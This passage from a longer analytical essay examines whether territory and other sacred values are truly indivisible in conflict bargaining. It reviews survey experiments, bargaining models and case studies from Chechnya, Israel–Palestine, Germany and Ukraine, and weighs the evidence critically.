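Toft's case is Russia's two wars in Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic in the Caucasus that declared independence in 1991. For the Chechens it was a homeland that no other land could replace. Moscow was less attached to the land but worried that if Chechnya left, Russia's many other ethnic republics might follow. It invaded in 1994. By the second war, which began in 1999, more Chechen fighters saw the struggle as religious, which fits Toft's point about time horizons.

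Some of the history fits less well. In 1994 Moscow signed a treaty giving wide autonomy to Tatarstan, another republic that had claimed sovereignty, so it was willing to divide powers even where it would not give up territory. In 1996 Russia and the Chechens ended the first war by postponing the question of Chechnya's status for up to five years. The truce broke down after three years, when Chechen militants invaded the neighbouring republic of Dagestan. The two sides could evidently agree on a temporary arrangement without settling who owned Chechnya, and their failure to make it last looks at least partly like a commitment problem.

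### What citizens accept

Songying Fang and Xiaojun Li (2020) tested one possible source of these beliefs in a survey experiment in China. They found that people were less willing to compromise over a territory when they believed that it had historically belonged to their country.

A similar experiment in Japan in 2016 gave the same result. Researchers asked 2,621 adults to read about a dispute between Japan and a neighbour over an island. The description varied at random. The island had historically belonged to Japan, to the neighbour or to nobody, the neighbour was militarily strong or weak, and the island either had economic value or might not. The respondents then judged four outcomes:

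- The two countries share both sovereignty and use.
- Japan is sovereign, but both countries use the island.
- Japan keeps the island and compensates the neighbour.
- Japan keeps the island and pays nothing.

Only 25% of respondents found shared sovereignty and use acceptable when the island had historically belonged to Japan, compared with 42% and 45% in the other two versions. Neither the neighbour's strength nor the island's value made a noticeable difference. It also didn't matter whether international organisations would monitor a deal that included compensation, so these respondents seemed to care more about the terms than about enforcement.

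About 16% of those who gave a definite opinion would accept only the last outcome, rejecting both a split and a side payment. This share was higher when Japan had owned the island. The researchers estimate that 57% of this group supported full military action, compared with 18% of everyone else. But 87% of the group also supported taking the dispute to an international body, so a refusal to compromise doesn't always mean a preference for war, at least in a country that doesn't control two of the three territories it disputes. In the Chinese survey, only 38% of the equivalent group supported arbitration.

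A few words about history were enough to change people's answers, which supports the view that indivisibility doesn't come from the land. The experiments also suggest that leaders could encourage the belief that land is indivisible. But respondents had nothing at stake when they answered questions about an imaginary island, and most still accepted some kind of compromise.

### Promises made for leverage

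A leader can also use the public's views as a bargaining tool. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar have modelled leaders who, before negotiations begin, publicly promise to win a certain amount. A leader who broke this promise would lose support at home. This makes the leader's threat to refuse anything less more credible, so the other side may have to offer more.

In the worked example, A's leader would accept any share above 0.5. Suppose the leader promises to get at least 0.65 of the province and would suffer a political loss worth 0.2 for signing a worse deal, but no such loss for going to war. A deal that gave A 0.6 would then be worth 0.4 to the leader, who would rather fight. The lowest share A accepts rises to 0.65. If B's leader makes a similar promise to get at least 0.45, the lowest share B accepts rises from 0.3 to 0.45.

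The table shows what each side can expect if they always settle in the middle of whatever bargaining range remains.

| | B makes no promise | B promises 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no promise** | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A 0.525, B 0.475 |
| **A promises 0.65** | A 0.675, B 0.325 | War: A 0.50, B 0.30 |

If both leaders make promises, they need 1.1 between them, but the province is worth only 1. They may both promise anyway, because each gains 0.075 by promising if the other stays silent and loses only 0.025 if the other promises too. If they decide at the same time, each does better to promise unless the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. War can therefore follow even though both sides know everything about each other's armies and costs and the province can be divided.

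Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason to negotiate in secret, before anyone has made a public demand. But secrecy is hard to keep. Near the end of Camp David, proposals on Jerusalem leaked to the press.

Governments can make it politically harder to back down over a territory by teaching their citizens that it is an inseparable part of the homeland. Henripin (2014), in *Intractable Territorial Conflicts and the Strategic Social Construction of Indivisible National Homelands*, calls this an "indivisibility claim" and describes it as a calculated gamble. The claim can win concessions, and it can make war less likely by showing the other side where the limit is, but it can also eliminate the bargaining range. In Henripin's account, leaders see this danger and sometimes accept it, whereas in Goddard's, deadlock is an unintended side effect of their rhetoric.

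### Telling a sincere claim from a tactical one

If claims are tactical, a government should make those it expects to gain from and keep quiet about those that would be dangerous. Henripin looked for this pattern in Communist Party newspapers published in China between 1946 and 2013. Beijing repeatedly stirred up nationalist feeling over Taiwan and Tibet but said remarkably little about Outer Mongolia, which it was just as eager to recover. The Soviet Union, China's most important ally, protected Outer Mongolia, and public anger over the territory might have pushed the two allies into conflict. *China's Historical Statecraft* considers Taiwan alongside Bolshoy Ussuriysky, an island on the Russian border. In 2004, China agreed to take only about half of the island.

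This is good evidence that Beijing chose which claims to promote, but weaker evidence that the claims it promoted were insincere. A government may believe in several claims and still promote only those it can promote without too much risk.

Another test is whether leaders ask for less in private. Arafat had agreed to Israeli sovereignty over the Western Wall before Camp David, and Israel dropped its opposition to any Palestinian sovereignty in East Jerusalem. Olmert later called Jerusalem's unity "more slogan than reality". The public positions on most of the city were therefore negotiable. Neither side conceded sovereignty over the Mount, even after extensive private bargaining. That suggests real conviction, though a negotiator might also save the most valuable concession for last.

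A claim is also more likely to be sincere if a country maintains it for a long time and gets nothing for it. Bolivia lost its sovereign access to the Pacific to Chile in a war that began in 1879. It has no realistic way of getting that access back, yet it has repeatedly rejected compromises over it. This has worked badly as a way of extracting concessions from Chile, but it may have been useful to Bolivian politicians at home. The best evidence of sincerity would therefore be a leader who kept to the claim and lost office for it.

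These tests apply to leaders, and the public may be sincere even when its leaders are not. The tactic Henripin describes depends on this, because a government can point to angry citizens only if they are really angry. The tactic may also outlast the leaders who chose it, since later leaders will have gone to the same schools and read the same newspapers as everyone else, and may believe what their predecessors taught because it was useful.

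## What happens when people are offered money to give up something sacred?

Bargaining theory normally assumes that a larger side payment makes a deal more attractive, or at worst makes no difference. Psychologists have tested this on people who say they wouldn't give something up at any price, including Israelis and Palestinians. In the best-known experiments, adding money to a peace deal made these people angrier and more supportive of violence, a result known as the backfire effect.

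### Trades that people find shameful

Psychologists call the exchange of a sacred value for money or other ordinary goods a taboo trade-off. Tetlock and colleagues asked students from American political groups how they felt about routine purchases, such as food or house cleaning, and about the sale of votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 2.7 for the routine trades and 4.5 for the taboo ones, though libertarians hardly objected to either.

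Just considering such a trade can also cause offence. In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Readers' average outrage was 1.5 if he quickly chose the boy, 3.4 if he chose the boy after a lot of thought, and 5.7 if he chose the hospital after a lot of thought. When he instead had to decide which of two sick children would get the only liver, readers thought better of him for taking his time.

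A government offered money for part of its homeland could be in a similar position. Its citizens might resent it for considering the offer, even if it eventually refused.

To find out who holds a value sacred, researchers often use a question from *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997). In a typical version, respondents consider causing the extinction of a fish species. They can say that they don't object, that they would accept it for a great enough benefit, or that they would not accept it no matter how great the benefit. Researchers treat only the last answer as evidence of a sacred value.

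Baron and Spranca suggest that such values are rules about what people may do, and only secondarily concern the consequences. This would explain why, in Baron and Leshner's *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), people who hold forests sacred tend to say that destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one. It would also explain why they say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would have no effect on the forests.

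### Peace deals with and without money

In experiments published in 2007, Ginges and colleagues presented realistic peace deals to people who might have had to live under them. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals, but only some held the issues sacred. Among the settlers, 46% said the Jewish people must never give up part of the Land of Israel, no matter how great the benefit. Among the students, 54% took the same position on both Jerusalem and the right of return, the claim of Palestinian refugees to go back to their former homes in what is now Israel. More than 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

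Ginges and colleagues then gave each participant one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. One set for the settlers went as follows:

- **Bare deal:** Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states.
- **Deal with money:** The terms are the same, but the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** The terms are the same, but the Palestinians also give up any claim to the right of return, which is sacred to them.

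The symbolic concession would be painful for the Palestinians but of little practical use to Israel, which would take in no refugees under the deal even without it.

The students read about a deal to give up Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the version with money, Israel would pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. Instead of money, another deal promised the settlers a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war and terrorism.

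Settlers and students who didn't hold the issue sacred reacted to the added benefit as bargaining theory predicts, becoming less angry and less inclined to support violent opposition to the deal. Those who did hold it sacred became angrier and more inclined to support violence, as did refugees who held the right of return sacred.

In the worked example, this is as if A offered B a payment of 0.4 and B counted it as a loss. If A assumed the offer was too low and raised it, B might become even more hostile.

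The refugees also complicate the division between people with sacred values and everyone else. *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013) reports that offers in exchange for the right of return had backfired even among refugees who didn't classify it as sacred. Perhaps the survey question misses some people who do hold it sacred. Or living in a community that holds it sacred may be enough to make an offer backfire, since Tetlock and colleagues define a sacred value by how a moral community treats it.

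### What a symbolic concession did

Symbolic concessions reduced opposition among people with sacred values. The table shows their effect on the odds of some extreme reactions. The last column converts the odds to percentages, assuming that 30% of people reacted this way to the bare deal.

| People with sacred values | Reaction | Odds multiplied by | Share, if 30% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian students | Intense anger and disgust | 0.518 | 18% |
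| Israeli settlers | Intense support for violence | 0.25 | 10% |
| Palestinian refugees | Joy on hearing of a suicide attack | 0.519 | 18% |

The concessions didn't make people more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal peacefully and successfully. If they had, they might have worked because a painful concession shows that the other side is serious, which would help with a commitment problem. In a separate test described by Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011) in *Psychology out of the Laboratory*, participants also saw no material value in the concessions. The researchers think the concessions worked by making the people who had to compromise feel less humiliated.

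People may therefore give up one sacred value for another, even if they won't give it up for money. Ginges and colleagues accept that such values aren't infinitely valuable, because people can rank them and trade one for another when they conflict. But opposing a deal less intensely isn't the same as agreeing to it. The table shows fewer people at the extremes, which might make a deal safer to sign without making it popular.

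### How large is the backfire effect?

Ginges and colleagues report odds for the symbolic concessions but only significance tests, not an effect size, for the backfire. The weakest result for support for violence among settlers and students has a *P* value of about 0.0065, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the money had no effect.

These tests were one-tailed, so they looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the *P* values. The weakest result for violence would then be about 0.013 and the weakest for anger about 0.005, both still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The choice of test matters more for the finding that symbolic concessions lowered settlers' average support for violence, because its *P* value was already about 0.06 and would rise to about 0.12.

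By a rough estimate, the effect was nearly 0.4 standard deviations among the settlers and about 0.3 among the students, whose groups were larger. The settler estimate is based on a one-tailed *P* value of 0.0065 and groups of about 92 people, which is their size if a third of the settlers with sacred values answered each version. Both estimates assume that the test compared only the people with sacred values who read the two versions, and that everyone answered both sets of deals.

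With an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the typical person offered the benefit would be more hostile than about 65% of those who read the deal without it, compared with 50% if the benefit had no effect. So the backfire effect seems to have been small to moderate, and many people probably reacted much as they would have without the money.

It is also unclear whether a larger offer backfires more. In their 2011 review, Ginges and colleagues write that people with sacred values felt more disgust as the incentive grew. The 2007 experiments can't show this, because each compared one benefit with none.

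A 2005 survey comes closer. It asked Palestinians whether it was acceptable for a "martyr's" family to request compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. People found larger requests less acceptable, whether or not they approved of suicide attacks. But the money was for a death that had already happened, and nobody had to give up a political claim to receive it.

Researchers also cannot assign sacred values at random. They randomly assigned the deal each person read, so the money probably did cause the extra anger. But people who answer "never" may also differ from others in their trust of governments or their experience of violence, and some of these differences could explain why they reacted badly to the offer. For example, a settler who distrusts the United States might suspect that something is wrong with a deal that includes a century of American payments.

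### Would they refuse real money?

The deals were hypothetical, so survey respondents lost nothing by expressing anger. They may bluff, as governments do, by sounding indignant at a price that would tempt them if the offer were real.

The evidence on behaviour is indirect. In an anonymous survey, settlers reported whether they had taken part in political violence and how effective they thought it was. The two were unrelated, which fits the idea that people don't decide whether to use violence only by calculating what it will achieve. But these were still self-reports, and the survey didn't offer the settlers any incentive to stop.

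Some researchers think many supposedly sacred values are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people call them priceless but trade them when they have to. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, point out that most research on public deference to sacred values concerns low stakes. They argue that this deference must decline as the stakes rise, because people can't commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause.

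Baron and Leshner tested how firmly students held such values. They asked 50 students whether any benefit could justify each of 13 acts, such as dumping waste in a river or cutting down an old forest. The students answered "never" 57% of the time. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make each act acceptable. They could do so for about half of the acts they had ruled out, but withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

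Most people who refused therefore still refused when mildly challenged. In later experiments, however, people were less absolute when the harm was small or unlikely. If this also applies to territory, people might accept a small change to a sacred border, or a small risk of losing land, more readily than answers to the original question suggest.

### Principles that people can afford

Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, tested the pseudo-sacred idea more directly. They had 212 business students negotiate in pairs over a forest, with one student representing a logging company and the other a Native American tribe that considered the forest sacred. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court. In some pairs, each side had a strong alternative to a deal because it believed it had only a 25% chance of losing in court.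 In the other pairs, each side believed its chance of losing was 75%.

Before the talks, some students wrote passionately about the principles at stake, and others wrote about how they would approach the negotiation. When both sides had strong alternatives to a deal, 21% of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4% of the others. When both had weak alternatives, 0% and 8% failed to agree, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to stand on principle when they have a strong alternative to a deal.

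In a dispute between states, war takes the place of the court case. A state can treat a stake as sacred if it expects to do well in a war, but it may become willing to trade the stake if it expects disaster. If so, states should hold most firmly to sacred claims when the other side has the least power to punish a refusal.

The experiment is weak evidence for this, partly because the sample was small. The difference between 21% and 4% is about five failed negotiations versus one. The students were also defending values they had been assigned for a class exercise. Most importantly, their score sheets allowed the sacred forest to be traded for other benefits. The tribe lost 800 points for each grove logged by the more damaging method and gained 400 for each educational facility the company agreed to sponsor, so two facilities made up for a grove. An experiment with these rules could hardly show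 whether someone would refuse any price for a homeland.

Ginges and colleagues broaden this criticism in the 2007 article, arguing that earlier experiments relied mostly on North American undergraduates and unrealistic scenarios. Their own study concerned a real conflict central to the participants' lives. Sheikh and colleagues add that people have killed, burned themselves alive and put their families at risk for values such as nation and democracy.

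Such sacrifices show that some people won't give in even when refusing means extreme loss, but not how many people are like this or whether the rest of a population would accept a deal.

The 2007 experiments also don't rule out that a larger payment would have worked. Israel had about seven million people at the time, so a payment of $1 billion a year came to roughly $140 per person annually. Small offers might insult people while very large ones persuade them. To test this, researchers would need to offer payments ranging from trivial to life-changing for the same compromise.

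How negotiators describe the payment may matter as much as its size. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. For example, Scientific American reports that people are more willing to sell their organs for transplants when told this is the only way to save lives. Vague language about costs and benefits can also hide that a trade-off is taboo.

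But giving the money a softer label doesn't always work. In the East Jerusalem experiment, the offer backfired even though the students read that the $1,000 a year was economic assistance.

### Other people's opinions, time and ways out

Sheikh and colleagues looked for other ways sacred values might prolong a conflict. In their first study, 1,200 Palestinian adults ranked eight values, including protecting the family, fairness to others and Palestinian control over the country's borders and airspace. Before the ranking, interviewers reminded some participants that other Palestinians supported this control, or that Israelis opposed it.

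People who didn't hold border control sacred ranked it higher when reminded of Palestinian support or Israeli opposition. They placed it almost two ranks below the average of the other values without a reminder, about one rank below after the reminder of Palestinian support, and 0.6 ranks below after the reminder of Israeli opposition. People who held it sacred placed it nearly one rank below the average in all three cases. Sheikh and colleagues conclude that sacred values resist social influence.

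This evidence is rather weak. Since 84% of participants held border control sacred, the comparison relies on only about 40 people in the control group who did not. Reminders about the right of return, a different issue, also led people who didn't hold border control sacred to rank it higher, by nearly as much. Perhaps those 40 or so people in the control group happened to rank it unusually low.

The reminders also had limited relevance for negotiators, who would want to know whether people soften when their own side starts to favour a compromise. No participant was told that other Palestinians were willing to give up border control.

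*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019), a study of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona, gives some reason to expect more flexibility. Participants rated their willingness to fight and die for various values and then saw how their peers had answered. When peers disagreed about sacred values, participants sensitive to peer influence showed activity in a brain region that earlier work linked to weighing downsides. The researchers took this as a sign that peers might change how people defend such values.

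In their second study, Sheikh and colleagues surveyed 555 Palestinians aged 11 to 19 about the Nakba, the Palestinian exodus that accompanied the foundation of Israel in 1948. Those who held the right of return sacred felt 0.7 points closer to the Nakba on a ten-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for how distant the Second World War felt. They were no worse than the others at estimating how many years had passed since then. They were also 17% to 26% less likely to say that Palestinians would never return. Among those who expected a return, participants who held the right sacred thought it would take about 16 years on average, compared with 21 for the rest.

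These results give some support to Toft's claim that nationalists and believers take an unusually long view, since people probably discount a distant victory less if it feels close. But the differences are modest, and neither finding about the future return would be statistically significant at the usual threshold in a two-tailed test.

Sheikh and colleagues also describe people with sacred values as blind to ways of escaping the conflict. They asked the young people to imagine an Israeli invasion and a chance to leave, either for the pilgrimage to Mecca or for training abroad that would help them serve their country later. Among those who held Jerusalem, the right of return and the recognition of Israel all sacred, 75% refused the pilgrimage and 65% refused the training, compared with 61% and 56% of the others. "Blind" seems too strong, since most of the comparison group also refused. Someone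 may also see a way out but think it dishonourable to take it.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Researchers have found the backfire effect in several other disputes. According to the 2011 review, it appeared among Indonesian students at Islamic schools, Indian Muslims asked about Kashmir, and Indian Hindus asked about the mosque site at Ayodhya. It also appeared among Iranians who considered their country's nuclear programme sacred.

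The range of countries and religions makes it less likely that the original result was specific to Israelis and Palestinians. But overlapping groups of researchers ran these studies using similar designs, and no unconnected team seems to have published an attempt to repeat the 2007 experiments. This is a serious gap, because a small or moderate effect in a politically charged survey could depend on how the researchers word the offers and classify the participants.

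More recent work has added little direct evidence about payments. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, notes that the most direct brain-imaging evidence on sacred values comes from people selected for their extreme views. That evidence is therefore a weak guide to how an ordinary voter would react to an offer. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent review from the same research programme as the original experiments, cautiously concludes that attempts to buy off committed opponents "could well backfire", but that cost-benefit calculation may also play a large part in struggles for power and resources.

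The 2021 Israeli study *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* tested how people responded to information about the conflict's possible harms. Information about losses influenced them more than information about gains. For non-religious Israelis, a concrete future threat to democracy could change attitudes to the conflict. This may be closer to the symbolic concessions of 2007 than to the payments, since people had to weigh the conflict against something else they cared about deeply.

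## Do citizens' sacred values bind governments, and can they fade?

In the experiments on payments, citizens said how they would react to a peace deal, but leaders decide whether to sign one. A leader who would personally be willing to sell a province may still refuse because some citizens hold it sacred. Those citizens could vote the leader out, stage a coup or revolt, bring someone who shares their view to power, or make any concession look like weakness.

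### How a minority can constrain a leader

A minority that cares about one issue above all others has more influence in an election than its size suggests. Suppose 70% of voters favour a deal and 30% oppose it. If a fifth of the opponents abandon the government over the deal and one in twenty of those in favour switch to it, the government loses 6 points of support and gains 3.5, a net loss of 2.5 points even though most voters favour the deal.

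Real elections are harder to interpret. Barak lost badly to Sharon in February 2001, after the failed talks on Jerusalem. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, ask whether his willingness to express regret to the Palestinians contributed to his defeat. But a Palestinian uprising had begun by then, and he might have lost anyway because of the violence. Armenian voters re-elected Nikol Pashinyan in 2021, seven months after he signed a ceasefire that handed over land around Nagorno-Karabakh. He had just lost a war, so voters may have thought he had no choice.

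The evidence on coups and revolts consists mostly of famous cases. In 1958, settlers and army officers in Algeria rebelled because they feared that the French government would negotiate with the independence movement, and the Fourth Republic fell. They supported Charles de Gaulle's return to power, but he then negotiated Algeria's independence, and a coup against him in 1961 collapsed within days. Islamist soldiers killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt two years after he signed a peace treaty with Israel, but Egypt kept the treaty. Such cases probably understate the effect of the threat of revolt, because a leader who quietly drops a deal for fear of a coup leaves little evidence of having done so.

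Armenia also shows how a country can end up with a leader who shares the sacred value. President Levon Ter-Petrosyan was willing to compromise over Nagorno-Karabakh, but resigned in 1998 after his own ministers opposed it. His successor, Robert Kocharyan, had previously led the territory. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and this case is hard to distinguish from a palace coup.

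The evidence on the fear of looking weak is mainly theoretical, such as Leventoğlu and Tarar's model of public promises. Atran and Axelrod offer a possible example from 2008, when Israel held the Palestinian faction Fatah responsible for rockets from Gaza, which its rival Hamas controlled. Blaming only Hamas might have preserved Israel's understandings with Fatah, but Atran and Axelrod think some Israelis would not have tolerated this while the country's honour was at stake.

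Governments sometimes override people with sacred values. Ginges and colleagues surveyed the Israeli settlers days before Israel began removing the settlements in Gaza, and Sharon went ahead even though members of his own party had voted against the plan. A US official told Atran and Axelrod that Sharon later regretted berating the settlers for wasting money and endangering soldiers, and wished he had called them heroes making another sacrifice. Settlers were a small part of the Israeli population, and Sharon could find support elsewhere, while Barak had less freedom to act in 2000 because of his coalition partners.

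### What leaders said when asked

In February and March 2007, Atran, Axelrod and their team put trade-offs like those in the surveys to leaders of Hamas, Fatah and Israel. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return for refugees. When the team added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he answered, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

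The team asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, whether he would seriously consider two states along the 1967 borders if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He said he would, if the Palestinians showed they meant it by changing their textbooks, and if border adjustments put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

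Atran and Axelrod conclude that leaders responded like their publics, except that leaders considered a symbolic concession necessary for serious talks but not enough in itself. The leaders' answers give the surveys some support, particularly Abu Marzouk's sharper refusal when money came up. But he heard the offers one after another, whereas each survey participant read one version chosen at random, so he may have become more emphatic simply because the team asked again. Netanyahu's reported answer contains no reaction to money. Both men also had reason to sound firm, or reasonable, to foreign researchers who would publish their words.

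Israel's dealings with West Germany show how a government acted when real money was at stake. Israel badly needed funds in its first years, but it refused to discuss payment until Germany publicly expressed contrition. In September 1951 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the "immeasurable suffering" of the Jews in a speech to the German parliament. Atran and Axelrod consider the speech half-hearted because it claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes, but it was enough to start negotiations. Many Israelis still considered German money an abomination, and protesters stoned Israel's parliament building in January 1952. The Israeli parliament approved the talks anyway, by 61 votes to 50.

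Leaders could also be more flexible in private than their movements' principles suggested. Ghazi Hamad, then spokesman for the Hamas-led Palestinian government, told the team that such a government could recognise Israel if most Palestinians approved this in a referendum, even if Hamas as a party kept calling for Israel's end. If he meant it, citizens could free leaders from sacred commitments as well as impose them.

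### How an issue becomes sacred

Gandhi made salt sacred to many Indians as part of his campaign against British rule, so an issue can become sacred quickly and without an ancient tradition. In three studies published in 2012, a team of psychologists and anthropologists tested their hypothesis that religious ritual helps make issues sacred, because it sets ordinary things apart from everyday use, and that a threat to the group strengthens this effect.

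In the first study, 334 American adults chose one statement from each of 31 opposing pairs, then said whether they would switch sides for any sum of money. People who prayed and attended services more often tended to refuse slightly more of these trades, but the correlation was only 0.10, so religious practice accounted for about 1% of the variation. The average participant refused 22 of the 31 trades. Because the pairs included being "a Mac" or "a PC", the measure probably also reflected some stubbornness.

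The second study was an experiment with 56 people in New York. Those who answered questions about their religious practice first treated 15.9 of 19 issues as sacred on average, compared with 13.5 among those who answered them afterwards. With so few people, a gap this size could fairly easily be due to chance (*P* ≈ 0.07, two-tailed).

The third study followed 600 Palestinians who were 8, 11 or 14 when it began. In 2006, 2007 and 2008, they reported how often they prayed and went to a mosque, and how far they agreed that Palestinians must always fear for their safety. In 2011 they answered the usual question about three issues. About 90% held sovereignty over East Jerusalem sacred, 87% the refusal to recognise Israel, and 84% the right of return. For Jerusalem and the right of return, but not for recognition of Israel, religious practice predicted sacred values more strongly among those who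 felt more threatened.

The researchers measured ritual and threat years before they measured the values, which is a strength. But they didn't measure the values at the start, so some of the children may have held them all along. Families that pray often and talk about danger may also teach their children that Jerusalem should never be traded away. The results fit the theory but don't show that ritual makes an issue sacred. The researchers also noted that nobody knew how preferences stop being sacred.

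### How lost land stops being homeland

Political scientists have partly answered this question for territory. In *How Homelands Change*, Shelef (2020) examined all the ethnic nationalist homelands that lost land between 1945 and 1996, and recorded whether people in each country still spoke of the lost land as part of the homeland. He then used survival analysis, a method for studying how long something lasts, to find out what made these claims end sooner. The claims were significantly less likely to persist in longer-lasting democracies, even after he controlled for other likely causes.

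Shelef compares the process to evolution. Parties differ in which lands they call part of the homeland, and over time the more successful parties' version displaces the rest. A party may win because of its economic policy, but its narrower definition of the homeland spreads as well. This can happen without any individual renouncing a sacred value. In a dictatorship, rival versions have less chance to compete.

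West Germany is one of his cases. After the Second World War, Germany lost its lands east of the rivers Oder and Neisse, mostly to Poland. Roughly twelve million Germans fled or were expelled from these lands and the rest of eastern Europe, and by 1950 expellees made up about a sixth of West Germany's population. Politicians courted their votes. In 1963 the Social Democrats told expellees from Silesia that "renunciation is betrayal". Two years later, a county administrator in Hanover promised expellee leaders that Germany would recover all the territory it had held in 1937 (Demshuk 2012).

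The Social Democrats changed course within a few years. In December 1970 their chancellor, Willy Brandt, signed a treaty with Poland that accepted the border as inviolable. Several members of parliament deserted his coalition over his eastern policy, and he survived a vote of no confidence in April 1972 by two votes. But in the election that November, his party won more votes than any other for the first time in West Germany's history. The reunited Germany permanently confirmed the border in 1990, as the other powers expected it to do as part of the settlement on unification. Germans who cared about the whole of the old homeland could therefore see the concession as a condition of recovering part of it.

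*The Shifting Contours of the German Homeland*, Shelef's chapter on the case, shows that political movements gave up the lost lands at different times, and that some never did. This fits his theory better than a sudden national change of heart would. But the claim may also have faded because few Germans still lived in the east and the Soviet army made recovery hopeless. Hopelessness alone can't be enough, since Bolivia has kept its claim to the coast for more than a century. Bolivia is also an awkward case for Shelef's theory, because it has been a democracy since 1982 and its parties have not let the claim go.

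The absence of Germans in the east may matter less than it seems. According to *Domestic Legitimacy, Coethnics Abroad, and the Shape of the Homeland*, members of the same ethnic group on lost land sustain a claim mainly where governments base their legitimacy on ethnicity, as many autocracies do. A country's people can also be more attached to some territories than to others. In an experiment in Serbia, *Uneven ground* found that Serbs felt differently about Kosovo, Bosnia and Montenegro, and that appeals to national identity did not always win more support than appeals to security or prosperity.

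Shelef studied public language, which may change before or after private belief does. The German claim also took 25 years to weaken enough for a chancellor to sign it away, which is longer than a mediator can wait in the middle of a war.

### Does refusal survive the cost of war?

Since May 2022, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked Ukrainians to choose between two statements, which are given in its *Readiness of the Ukrainian population for territorial concessions*. One is that Ukraine may give up some territory to achieve peace quickly and stay independent. The other is that Ukraine should "under no circumstances" give up territory, even if the war lasts longer and threatens independence. The second answer resembles the one researchers use to identify sacred values.

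In May 2022, 82% of Ukrainians considered territorial concessions unacceptable, according to Ukrinform's *For 82% of Ukrainians, territorial concessions unacceptable*. Bukvy's *1 in 3 Ukrainians say they can accept territorial concessions* reports that, until May 2023, only 8–10% would accept losing territory, but a year later 32% would. The share refusing concessions then settled at a little over half. It was 53% in the late 2025 survey described in Pohorilov's *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions, 39% back freezing the front line* (2026).

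The answers also depend heavily on what Ukraine would give up and get in return. RBC-Ukraine breaks down the late 2025 survey by type of concession. A year later, KIIS randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a deal over the Donbas, the eastern region that Russia demands in full. Grushetskyi reports the results in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*.

| Survey | Concession | Reject | Accept |
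|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Freeze the front line without recognising Russian ownership | 50% | 39% |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Officially recognise some territory as Russian | 58% | 25% |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Hand over land that Ukraine still controls | 66% | 18% |
| Nov–Dec 2026 | Leave the Donbas for unspecified Western security guarantees | 61% | 33% |
| Nov–Dec 2026 | Leave the Donbas first, then get limited guarantees without US troops | 75% | 19% |
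| Nov–Dec 2026 | Leave the Donbas after Western troops arrive with a duty to repel Russia | 51% | 42% |

Each version of the Donbas question went to about 320 to 355 people, which gives a margin of error of 7 points. The 24-point gap between the weakest and strongest guarantees is far too large to be due to chance, but the 10-point gap between the unspecified and strongest guarantees only just exceeds the margin of error.

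This pattern suggests that many Ukrainians refuse because of a commitment problem. The land includes Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, which Ukraine still holds, and giving them up could make a later Russian attack easier, much as the Finns feared in 1939. People with that worry should care who sends troops and when, and they evidently do. Still, half reject even the strongest version. Some may hold the land sacred, and others may doubt that Western soldiers would fight.

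The share of Ukrainians who reject the basic Donbas deal has risen and fallen during 2026 without a clear trend. It was 52% in January, according to Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Most Ukrainians reject giving up Donetsk Oblast to Russia* (2026) reports 62% in early March and 57% in April. The share was 61% in both October and the latest survey. Willingness to endure the war for as long as necessary fell from 62–63% in October to 55%, mostly because more people were unsure. All these polls leave out Ukrainians abroad and under occupation, and people may hesitate in wartime to tell a stranger on the phone that they would give up land.

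*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) tested whether people weigh land against lives by interviewing 2,580 Ukrainians in person around the end of 2024. Participants chose between two war strategies at a time, which varied at random in the territory lost, the kind of government Ukraine would have, the soldiers and civilians killed, and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike. Half the participants saw much higher death tolls and nuclear risks, with up to 160,000 soldiers killed within a year and a nuclear risk of up to 45%.

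The higher costs barely changed the results. People also did not become more willing to accept deaths when a strategy would save more territory, as they would if they were weighing lives against territory. They paid more attention to casualties when both strategies led to the same political and territorial outcome. But giving up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk now reduced a strategy's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, compared with 20 in a similar experiment in July 2022.

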